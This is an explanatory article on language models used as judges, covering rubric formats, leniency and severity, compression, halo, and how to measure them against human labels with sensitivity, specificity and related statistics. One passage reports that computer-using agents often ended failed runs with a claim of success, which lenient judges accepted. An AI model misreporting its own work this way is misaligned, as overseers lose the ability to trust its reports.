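# Scoring text with language model judges: leniency on numerical scales and when to use pass/fail judgments

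## What a judge is asked to return

A language model judge is a large language model that grades text, usually written by another model. Developers use judges to compare versions of a chatbot, look for errors in summaries, mark student essays and supply a training signal for new models. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and in *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call it the default approach for evaluating text generation at scale.

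The alternative to a model judge is to pay people to read. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Older automatic measures compare a text with a reference answer, but a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii doesn't have one. A model judge can work without a reference answer, and it is cheap. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, paid about $22 to grade 1,600 summaries with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and $1.30 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Model judges can also handle volumes that no panel of teachers would take on. For an audit of essay grading, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran a panel of up to 12 judges over 2,377 essays, several times each, in more than 110,000 calls.

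Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure measures agreement about which of two answers is better. It doesn't show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low, because a judge that added two points to every score would still pick the same winners.

Researchers distinguish pairwise judging, where the model picks the better of two texts, from pointwise judging, where it grades one text alone. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mohammadkhani and Beigy, 2025) presents a system that does both. Grading too generously is a problem in pointwise judging but not in pairwise judging, because generosity toward both texts in a pair cancels out.

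### The grading request

A grading request is a prompt made up of the task, the text, the rubric and the output format. The rubric is the written instructions for what the judge should grade and how. Each requirement or quality in the rubric is a criterion.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gives a full example of a prompt for rating summaries of news articles. The prompt starts with the task (rate one summary on one metric), then gives the criterion, "Coherence (1-5)", and defines coherence. A short list of evaluation steps follows, which the model itself drafts from the task and the criterion. The article and the summary come next, and the prompt ends with a blank form for the score only.

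The prompt that Zheng and colleagues used for grading single answers is much shorter. It lists six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and creativity, and requires a brief explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract. It does not define the qualities or describe what separates a 6 from a 7, so the judge has to supply those standards itself.

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a language model to summarize the leaflets that come with medicines. Each summary must state the dose, name the main warning, use plain language and stay under 150 words. One leaflet covers a tablet that people with a stomach ulcer must not take. The model's summary gives the correct dose, uses plain language and is 120 words long. But it doesn't mention ulcers, and in place of the warning it has the sentence "Speak to your doctor if you have other health problems."

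To grade this summary, the judge also needs the leaflet so that it can check the dose. The task, the two texts and the four requirements can stay the same across requests. The pharmacy still has to choose the output format.

### One number, several scores or a list of verdicts

The simplest choice is an aggregate score, a single number for the whole summary. On a numerical scale (an ordered set of more than two scores) from 1 to 10, the judge might return an 8 with a sentence praising the clear language. A pharmacist who sees the 8 cannot tell whether the summary lost two points over the ulcer warning or a clumsy phrase. The explanation may help, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that such explanations are after-the-fact rationalizations and do not replace human review.

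For a weighted multi-dimensional score, the judge rates each quality separately, say 10 for the dose, 3 for the warning, 8 for plain language and 10 for length. The pharmacy has decided beforehand that these count for 30, 40, 20 and 10 percent, so the total is 6.8. The separate ratings show that the warning is the weak spot. A numerical scale seems odd for some of these qualities, however. A dose is right or wrong, so it is hard to say what a 6 for the dose would mean.

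Independent binary criteria avoid that difficulty. The judge receives a list of checks and returns a pass/fail verdict on each: the summary states the correct dose (pass), names the ulcer warning (fail), uses plain language (pass), stays under 150 words (pass). The last check does not need a judge, because a few lines of code can count words. Plain language is harder to judge as pass/fail because it comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how plain a summary must be to pass.

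*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, uses names for these designs that education researchers had long before language models. It calls the single score holistic, the separate ratings analytic and the list of yes/no checks atomic. In the survey's phrasing, a judge applying an atomic criterion answers "whether" rather than "how much".

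Current systems differ in how they collect verdicts. *MARCA* (2026), a benchmark for models that search the web in English and Portuguese, gives its judge the question, the answer and the whole checklist, and the judge returns "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for every item with a brief explanation. *Autorubric*, a software framework, makes a separate call to the model for each criterion and allows a third verdict, "cannot assess". The pharmacy could use that option if a scanned leaflet were missing the page of warnings. The framework also lets developers mix types of criteria within one rubric, so the dose and the warning could be pass/fail while plain language keeps a graded scale.

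### One pass/fail verdict is not many

The phrase "pass/fail judging" covers two different requests. In the first, a judge reads the whole summary and returns pass or fail. This is still an aggregate score, on a two-value scale. The judge must decide on its own whether a missing warning outweighs a correct dose and clear prose, and the output does not show how it decided. One judge might fail the leaflet summary for the missing warning while another might pass it as good overall, and both would have followed their instructions.

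When a judge returns a verdict on every criterion, the developer, rather than the judge, decides how to combine them. The leaflet summary has three passes and one fail. A pharmacy that requires all four passes would reject it, while one that uses the share of passes would score it 0.75.

*CheckEval* breaks a quality such as fluency into yes/no questions and uses the share of "yes" answers as the score, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. Twenty questions allow 21 different scores, a finer scale than the 1–5 rating they replace. Evidence in favor of *CheckEval* therefore supports asking many small questions, but it does little to show whether one pass/fail verdict on the whole text would beat a 1–5 rating.

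### How the designs arrived

Numerical scores came first. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions for testing chatbots, together with the 1–10 grading prompt described above. G-Eval appeared the same year with its 1–5 ratings for separate qualities, and both became standard points of comparison. Liu and colleagues had already noticed two problems with such ratings. On some tasks one score, such as the 3 on a 1–5 scale, dominated the results, and because models nearly always answered in whole numbers, many texts tied. Their remedy was to use the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model gives to each possible score $s_i$, and to report the average

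$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i ,$$

so that a summary could receive 2.59 instead of a whole number.

Checklist methods followed in 2024. Lee and colleagues designed *CheckEval* because judges that rated on 1–5 scales often disagreed with one another and had trouble telling good texts apart. *TICK*, from the same year, generates a separate checklist for each task from the instruction that the graded text was supposed to follow. Checklists have since become common tooling, and the *AutoChecklist* software package (2026) offers five strategies for generating them. Numerical scales are still used, and frameworks such as *Autorubric* support both scales and checklists.

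### Leniency, severity, compression and halo

In any format, a judge's output can differ from what careful human graders would give. Leniency is a systematic tendency to grade higher than the human graders, and severity is the opposite tendency. The offset, the judge's mean score minus the human mean on the same texts, measures both. Compression means that the judge uses a narrower range of scores than the human graders do. Halo means that the judge's overall impression of a text influences scores that should be separate.

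The invented scores below, on a 1–10 scale, show each pattern by itself for two other summaries of the leaflet, A and B.

| Grader | A: dose | A: warning | A: language | B: dose | B: warning | B: language | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Lenient judge | 9 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Severe judge | 7 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Compressed judge | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
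| Judge with halo | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The lenient judge has an offset of +1 and the severe judge an offset of −1. The other two have an offset of zero, so a developer who compared only the means would find nothing wrong with either. But the compressed judge gives scores from 4 to 6 where people gave scores from 2 to 9. The judge with halo correctly rates A as the better summary, but then gives A a 7 for its warning, where people gave a 4. Real judges mix these patterns. Leniency and compression together produce scores that bunch near the top of the scale.

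Pass/fail verdicts can be lenient too. If people would pass 60 of 100 summaries and the judge passes 80, the judge is lenient. The pass rates alone don't show which summaries it got wrong, so evaluators separately measure the share of acceptable texts that the judge passes (sensitivity) and the share of unacceptable texts that it fails (specificity).

All four terms come from research on human raters, such as teachers who mark essays and managers who appraise staff. The psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote about halo in 1920. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003), a guide to the statistics, covers leniency and severity, halo, and central tendency, a preference for the middle of the scale. A journal editorial, *Rater effects*, describes severity and leniency as generally considered the most pervasive and damaging of these effects, and treats central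 tendency as one form of restricted range, the older name for compression. In *Rating the Ratings* (1980), Saal, Downey and Lahey reviewed more than 20 articles from three psychology journals and found that the same errors were defined and measured inconsistently.

One ambiguity survives in work on language models: severe compared with whom? The editorial allows either a benchmark or a group of other raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a standard model from the human research to judges that rate summaries on a five-point scale:

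$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives the higher of two neighboring scores. Those odds rise with how good the summary is, $\theta_i$. They fall with the severity of the rater, $\rho_r$, the difficulty of earning high scores on the quality being rated, $\delta_d$, and the height of the step from one score to the next, $\tau_c$. The model therefore separates a harsh rater from a weak summary. But the study fits the equation to human raters and to judges separately, so $\rho_r$ only ranks a judge among other judges. If every judge were two points too generous, $\rho_r$ would not show it. Leniency here is relative to a human reference, so measuring it requires human scores on the same texts.

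Compression and halo also need a human comparison because narrow or similar scores can be correct. If all the leaflet summaries are good, they should all score high. Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla (2026) argue in *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* that a restricted spread of scores in human appraisals is not in itself evidence of poor measurement, and that much depends on whether the scores have to tell people apart. Likewise, a model that writes clearly may also tend to get doses right. Sunkavalli therefore counts as halo only the correlation between sub-scores that real differences in quality do not explain.

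Halo also depends on whether the developer asks for the scores together or separately. In Sunkavalli's test, scoring each quality in a separate call halved halo compared with scoring them all in one. Lee and colleagues had found no noticeable difference in performance between asking their yes/no questions one at a time and asking several together. The two results are compatible because a judge's scores can match human scores equally well either way, even if one impression affects all its sub-scores. A single call may be good enough for a pharmacy that only wants a total, but separate calls are safer if it wants to know whether the warning is missing.

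## Measuring leniency against human labels

A developer can find out whether a judge is lenient by having people grade a sample of the same texts and comparing the two sets of grades. Many researchers skip this step. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Of the papers from 2025, 46% used a model judge, but only 16% checked the judge against human evaluation.

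The check is to draw the texts, have people label them, run the judge on them and compute the difference between the judge's results and the human labels. On a numerical scale, this difference is the offset. Pass/fail verdicts need two numbers, sensitivity and specificity.

### Drawing and labeling the texts

The sample needs enough bad texts, since a lenient judge gets those wrong. Suppose 7.5% of the pharmacy's leaflet summaries are unacceptable. A random draw of 200 would contain about 15 bad ones. If the judge caught a quarter of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about 22 percentage points. With 100 bad summaries, it would be about 8 points.

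The pharmacy can therefore include more bad summaries than it would normally see. This doesn't distort sensitivity or specificity, because each describes only one group of texts, but it does distort the overall pass rate, which the pharmacy should measure on ordinary summaries.

One way to collect bad texts is to use models of different ability. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of computer-using agents, which are models that operate websites and apps for a user. Agents from four model families carried out tasks, and 57% of the 1,019 recorded runs failed. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several models because a judge may treat some models' output differently.

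The bad texts should resemble the ones the judge will score in practice. Sun and colleagues built a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones the human labelers had disagreed about. GPT-4o caught 69% of the failures in the full set but only 17% of those in the hard set.

People should label the texts by the same rules as the judge, without seeing its verdicts. How many people each text needs depends on the task. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) first had three people grade the same 1,200 model answers to trivia questions. Each grader matched the majority 98.5% of the time on average, so one grader per answer was enough for the rest. Agent runs are harder to grade. Sun and colleagues used three labelers for every run and sent disagreements to two senior reviewers. The labeling took roughly 800 hours.

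### The offset on a numerical scale

Tiwari (2026) measured the offsets of two small open models in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and their average score for each answer served as the human reference. Each model scored every answer three times with a shared rubric, and Tiwari averaged those scores too. Both judges were lenient, with offsets of +23.0 for Llama 3 8B and +9.5 for Qwen2.5 7B.

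Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an offset, so Tiwari also reports the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap regardless of direction. It was 27.7 points for Llama and 18.6 for Qwen. Together, the two measures imply that more than nine-tenths of Llama's total disagreement with people came from scoring higher than they did, compared with about three-quarters of Qwen's.

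These offsets may not hold for other texts. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, tiny by current standards. Many of them were probably poor, and a judge has much more room to overrate a poor answer than to underrate it. Newer judges gave scores much closer to people's on a narrower task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. On a 1–7 scale, the average offset, ignoring its direction, was 0.11 points. Llama's offset of +23 would be about 1.4 points on that scale.

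### Sensitivity and specificity

For pass/fail verdicts, the evaluator groups the texts by human label and counts the judge's verdicts in each group. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable texts that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable texts that it fails.

A false pass is an unacceptable text that the judge passes, and a false fail is an acceptable text that it fails. Terminology varies between papers. Sun and colleagues call the two rates "success recall" and "fail recall". In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, a "positive" is a violation, so lenient errors count as false negatives.

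In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a wide gap between the two rates. They had 14 language models write feedback on the errors in 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged the feedback. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version, the test results and the feedback. It had to list the student's mistakes before marking each piece of feedback valid or invalid.

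People labeled the feedback from six of the models, marking a piece invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity), but they also accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback (a specificity below 25%).

The table applies a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% to 1,000 outputs, first using the study's share of invalid outputs and then assuming that half are invalid.

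| | 75 invalid | 500 invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs passed | 888 of 925 | 480 of 500 |
| Invalid outputs passed | about 56 of 75 | 375 of 500 |
| Accuracy (share of verdicts that are right) | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Judge's pass rate | 94.4% | 85.5% |
| True share of valid outputs | 92.5% | 50% |

With few invalid outputs the judge looks good. About 91% of its verdicts are right, and its pass rate is only two points too high. But a judge that passed everything would do better still, with an accuracy of 92.5%. When half the outputs are invalid, the same judge reports a pass rate of 85.5% for a model that is right half the time. If $\theta$ is the true share of acceptable texts,

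$$\text{pass rate} = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

The second term grows with the share of bad texts. A developer who checks a judge on a strong model's output and then uses it on a weak model's output moves from the first column of the table toward the second.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception among the 14 judges. It caught the most bad feedback, with the highest specificity (53.5%), but had the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). If half the outputs were invalid, its pass rate would be 65%, much closer to the true 50% than the lenient judge's 85.5%. If only 7.5% were invalid, its pass rate would be 81%, which is 11.5 points too low and a worse estimate than the lenient judge's. The largest error that Jain and colleagues report for a single judge was an underestimate. That judge rated 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback as valid, while people rated 92.8%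 as valid.

The judges also tended to make the same mistakes, with all 14 passing the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each had independently passed three-quarters of it, all 14 would have passed only about 2% of it. These shared errors limit how much voting can help, although Jain and colleagues did get better estimates from a voting rule and from a regression.

Judges can share mistakes, which is a reason not to replace human labels with the judges' majority verdict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used majority labels in a separate pass/fail test, in which judges compared answers to hard questions with the known correct answers. The majority verdict became the label where at least 90% of their 60 judge setups agreed, so the test cannot detect a mistake that nearly all the judges share. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that using these labels weakens their findings.

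### Lenient and severe pass/fail judges

More recent judges do better, but many are still lenient. Sun and colleagues tested 27 of them and found three false passes for every false fail. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, had a sensitivity of 91.1% and a specificity of 88.9%. Qwen3-VL-30B was far more lenient, passing 99.8% of the successful runs but also more than half of the failed ones. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work, so they often passed failed runs that ended with a claim of success. This may matter less for judges of plain text, which usually have access to the whole text.

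A few judges in the same test were too strict. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, caught 87.2% of the failures but passed only 80.9% of the successes. In *UDHRBench*, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while the fourth, ChatGPT, did the reverse.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, found that its judge was clearly severe. The judge passed 62% of the answers, while the human graders passed 72%. Of all the answers, 10.8% were false fails and only 0.9% were false passes, which gives a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of about 97%.

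The difference is partly due to the human grading standards. The legal judge failed some accurate answers for not being specific enough, while the human graders accepted such answers. In the trivia test by Thakur and colleagues, the guidelines required human graders to reject underspecified answers, but the judges often accepted them. A judge that treated vague answers the same way in both tests could therefore be strict by one standard and lenient by the other.

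All these judges chose between two verdicts, so leniency is not limited to numerical scales. Replacing a 1–10 score with pass/fail does not by itself remove it.

### Separating judgment from a habit of approval

A judge with a specificity of 25% might approve almost everything, or it might often be wrong about both good and bad text. Thakur and colleagues proposed a simple model to distinguish these cases. The judge applies the criteria and gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$. Otherwise, it returns "correct" with probability $P_+$, regardless of the text's quality.

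An acceptable text can pass in two ways. Either the judge applies the criteria, or it doesn't and says "correct" anyway. An unacceptable text can fail in two similar ways. So

$$\text{sensitivity} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+$$

$$\text{specificity} = P_c + (1-P_c)(1-P_+).$$

Adding the two equations cancels $P_+$ and leaves $1 + P_c$ on the right, which gives

$$P_c = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

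Subtracting the second equation from 1 gives $1-\text{specificity} = (1-P_c)P_+$. Since $1-P_c$ equals $2-\text{sensitivity}-\text{specificity}$,

$$P_+ = \frac{1-\text{specificity}}{2-\text{sensitivity}-\text{specificity}}.$$

The numerator of $P_+$ is the rate of false passes among bad texts, and the denominator is that rate plus the rate of false fails among good texts. $P_+$ is 0.5 when the two rates are equal and close to 1 when the false-pass rate is much higher than the false-fail rate.

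A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% has a $P_c$ of 0.21 and a $P_+$ of $0.75/0.79$, or about 0.95. Under the model, this judge applies the criteria to about a fifth of the outputs and approves 95% of the rest. On agent runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had a $P_c$ of 0.80 and a $P_+$ of 0.56, so it leaned only slightly toward approval.

Putting $P_c$ and $P_+$ into the formula for the pass rate shows when a judge's overall result is too high:

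$$\text{pass rate} - \theta = (1-P_c)(P_+ - \theta).$$

The judge's pass rate overstates the true share of acceptable texts when that share is below $P_+$, and understates it when the share is above $P_+$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold directly from sensitivity and specificity. Even the very lenient judge in the example would underrate a model that was right more than 95% of the time. For example, it would fail 4% of the outputs even if all of them were valid.

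$P_c$ equals Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. Collot and colleagues show that the difference a judge measures between two models' pass rates is the true difference multiplied by $P_c$. If $P_c$ is 0.21, a model that is really 10 points better has a pass rate only 2.1 points higher according to the judge.

Thakur and colleagues' 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. They compared 11 language model judges on answers to 400 trivia questions, and $P_+$ ranged from 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, excluding one odd value. GPT-4 Turbo leaned toward approval when it erred, yet the average score it gave the nine tested models was about one point below the human average of 69.8%. The formula predicts this when the true share is slightly above $P_+$.

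The odd value of 0.19 for the judge JudgeLM is probably a mistake. It would mean that JudgeLM is severe, but its published scores average almost five points above the human ones.

The model summarizes a judge's errors but doesn't explain how the judge reaches a verdict. Real errors are not random and depend on what is wrong with the answer. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the trivia answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the underspecified ones. A developer who sees a high $P_+$ still has to read the false passes to learn what the judge overlooks.

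### Why common measures miss leniency

The more lenient of two judges can have the higher accuracy when bad texts are rare. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violated a safety policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Judge B had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, although it let through far more violations.

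When most texts are bad, a judge can seem accurate by failing all of them. In the hard set of agent runs, about 70% were failures, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have been about as accurate as the best real judge, which scored 69.7%.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because it doesn't depend on the share of bad texts. It is a good way to choose a judge for comparing models, but measuring leniency requires looking at both rates separately, because their average doesn't show the direction of the errors. A lenient judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity has the same balanced accuracy as an extremely severe judge with the two figures reversed.

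Correlation, like pairwise agreement, does not detect leniency, because adding the same number of points to every score leaves both unchanged. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that reported correlations between judges and medical experts, with a median of 0.69. The review warns that correlation shows whether a judge preserves the order of the experts' scores, not whether it assigns the same labels. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of them also reached a human level of chance-corrected agreement on individual items. This agreement measure also does not show whether a judge is lenient or severe when it disagrees with people.

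Agreement on rankings has the same weakness. Thakur and colleagues ranked their nine models by human grades and by each judge's grades. Mistral 7B's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the human one, but its scores averaged 10 points too high. A plain text search that accepted any answer containing the reference answer reached 0.99, but its scores averaged about 15 points too low. A developer could use either judge to find the best model, but not to estimate how often that model was right.

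Running the judge again to see whether the score stays the same doesn't reveal leniency. In Tiwari's test, Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, yet it had an offset of +23.

### Three measures called leniency

Studies use "leniency" for at least three quantities. The first is the offset, which for pass/fail verdicts is the judge's pass rate minus the human pass rate. The second is $P_+$, which Thakur and colleagues call leniency bias. The third, used by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, is the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. These quantities can give very different impressions of the same judge, as the example with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity shows.

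| Measure | 7.5% invalid | 50% invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Offset in pass rate | +1.9 points | +35.5 points |
| $P_+$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share of errors that are false passes | 60% | 95% |

Only $P_+$ is unaffected by the share of invalid outputs. The offset is the most useful figure for judging how wrong a reported pass rate is, but it applies only to sets with a similar mix of good and bad texts.

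The share of errors that are false passes needs the most care, because it doesn't show how many errors there were. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's pass/fail test, accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across all 60 setups, and the average setup made only about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. Yet on the questions where nearly all setups agreed, the share of errors that were false passes ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

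*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, reports that 60–65% of its three best judges' errors were false passes. The judge in the table has a similar share when 7.5% of the outputs are invalid, and so would a much more accurate judge that graded more bad answers. Readers can't tell from this share how many bad answers a judge would pass unless they also know how many good and bad texts it graded. Evaluators can avoid this problem by publishing four counts: acceptable texts passed and failed, and unacceptable texts passed and failed. Readers can compute all three measures from these counts.

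## How judges err on numerical scales

Many judges using numerical scales give scores that are too high and too close together. Others score much lower than people do, sometimes on similar text. Most of the evidence for high scores comes from model-written answers, and the clearest evidence for low scores comes from student essays, but both patterns have exceptions.

### Scores that bunch near the top

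Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, gave 12 judges 5,000 prompts with two responses each. In each pair, the response GPT-4 preferred was labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The judges rated each response alone, without a reference answer, on 1–5 and 1–10 scales. Chosen responses nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, and rejected responses scored only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically as a judge, gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8.

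Scores this close together produce many ties. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 70B agreed with the known preference in 50.1% of pairs if ties count as wrong and in 92.6% if they count as right. The difference is the share of ties. The table shows this calculation for Llama 70B and for InternLM2.5 20B, which tied most often.

| Judge and scale | Chosen response scored higher | Tie | Rejected response scored higher |
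|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for both judges but helped Llama 70B far more than InternLM. Llama 70B's share of ties fell by about 15 points, and roughly 11 of those points became correct judgments. InternLM's fell by about 35 points, which split almost evenly between correct and incorrect judgments, about what random guessing would produce on those pairs.

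The scores were also unstable. Each judge scored every response ten times, with some randomness in its output. The most consistent judges gave their most common score in 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40–50%. When most scores are within a point or two of each other, a one-point change can reverse the ranking of two responses. Girrbach and colleagues therefore prefer scores computed from the model's internal probabilities.

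This is strong evidence of bunching but weaker evidence of leniency. No person scored these responses, and a rejected response is only the worse of two, so it may still deserve a 7. Girrbach and colleagues list average ratings for a different set of 2,001 responses, from the FLASK benchmark, where GPT-4 was slightly harsher than the human raters (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.81).

Leniency is easier to detect when many of the answers are known to be wrong. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, collected research-level mathematics problems, each with one solution by an expert and nine by language models. Five of the ten solutions to each problem were incorrect. Two judges from the Qwen3 family still gave most solutions scores near 10 out of 10. Two judges from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, using the same prompt, spread their scores across the scale.

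Bunching had little effect on the ranking in this test. A correct solution outscored an incorrect one 69.5% of the time with the larger Qwen3 judge and 71.4% with the larger GPT-OSS judge, with ties counted as half. But Son and colleagues averaged 64 scores per solution, which can separate two solutions that usually both get a 10. A developer who collects only one score per solution would probably see many more ties.

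### Leniency in Arabic answers and executive ratings

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges' grades with those of native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic on 302 model answers. No judge graded a model from its own company. Four judges were lenient, scoring above the human grades by an average of 2.0 percentage points (Grok 4.3), 3.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 6.1 (Claude Opus 4.7) and 6.6 (Qwen Plus). GPT-5.4 was slightly severe, averaging 1.1 points below the human grades. Grok 4.3 was the least lenient of the four, but its grades had the largest average gap from the human grades, 13.0 points in either direction.

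These judges gave pass/fail verdicts on weighted criteria instead of choosing a number from a scale, and a formula turned the verdicts into a percentage. Some criteria added points for required content, while others subtracted points for errors. The human grader wrote the error criteria after reading the answer, and only for errors they had found, so a judge that disagreed with one of these criteria could only raise the score. This design pushes all the offsets upward, so the four positive ones may overstate how lenient the judges would be with a fixed list of criteria.

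In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executive of every company in the S&P 500 stock index, giving it only the names of the executive and the company. On a scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"), about 60% received a 3 ("meets expectations"), and the model hardly ever used the two lowest scores. Published ratings of employees by human managers are similar, with most people at the midpoint or one level above it and very few in the bottom two levels.

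No objective score exists for a chief executive, so Rilke and Sliwka then defined the scale by rank. A 5 meant the best 20% of these executives, a 4 the next 20%, and so on, so the average should be 3. GPT-5-mini gave 0.2% of them a 1 and 3.4% a 2, and its average was 3.57. The offset is therefore about +0.57, calculated without any human labels. Rating five executives in one prompt spread the scores out more, but only 0.8% received a 1 and the average rose further.

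These ratings reflect what the model already associated with each name. In Rilke and Sliwka's second study, which is closer to ordinary judging, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five set levels of quality, and a separate run of the model rated them without being told the levels. With the verbal scale, most applications written at the lowest level received a 2 or a 3. The model rated the good applications more accurately, so the leniency mostly affected the weak ones.

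### Judges that mark below people

Sunkavalli's essay audit suggests the opposite. It was pre-registered, so its main hypotheses and the rules for testing them were fixed before data collection. The Portuguese part used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Graders on public essay-correction websites had scored each essay from 0 to 200 on each of five competencies, for a total of up to 1,000. Twelve judges scored the same essays three times each with the official rubric, and only one judge was lenient.

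| Judge | Offset (points out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

The table shows six of the judges, including both extremes. Across all 12, the offsets spanned 219 points, while the correlations stayed between .47 and .56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, but their average scores differed by 149 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation and was also one of the most severe judges.

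The English part used 1,400 essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored every essay. The essays came from four sets, each with its own prompt and scale. All eleven judges scored the essays too low on every set, by 1% to 42% of the score range. The two human raters differed by only about 1%. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge in Portuguese, scored the English essays too low by an average of 19% of the range.

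In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found low scores on a wider mix of texts. They divided samples from seven benchmarks with human ratings into nine panels, seven of which used mostly numerical scales. The table gives the offsets of three language model judges on those seven panels, in scale levels. Because the scales differ in length, offsets are easier to compare across a row than down a column.

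| Texts | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | −1.28 | −0.77 | −1.16 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | −0.48 | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Long answers to everyday questions (LFQA) | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.16 |
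| Dialogue replies (USR, PersonaChat) | −0.27 | −0.39 | −0.33 |

The study also tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One, Jev, was severe on the same six panels as the language models. The other, Perplexity's Decider, scored below the raters on four panels and above them on three. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why Decider did so much better on the learner essays, where its offset was −0.46. On the two panels with pass/fail criteria, the three language models sometimes scored above the raters and sometimes below.

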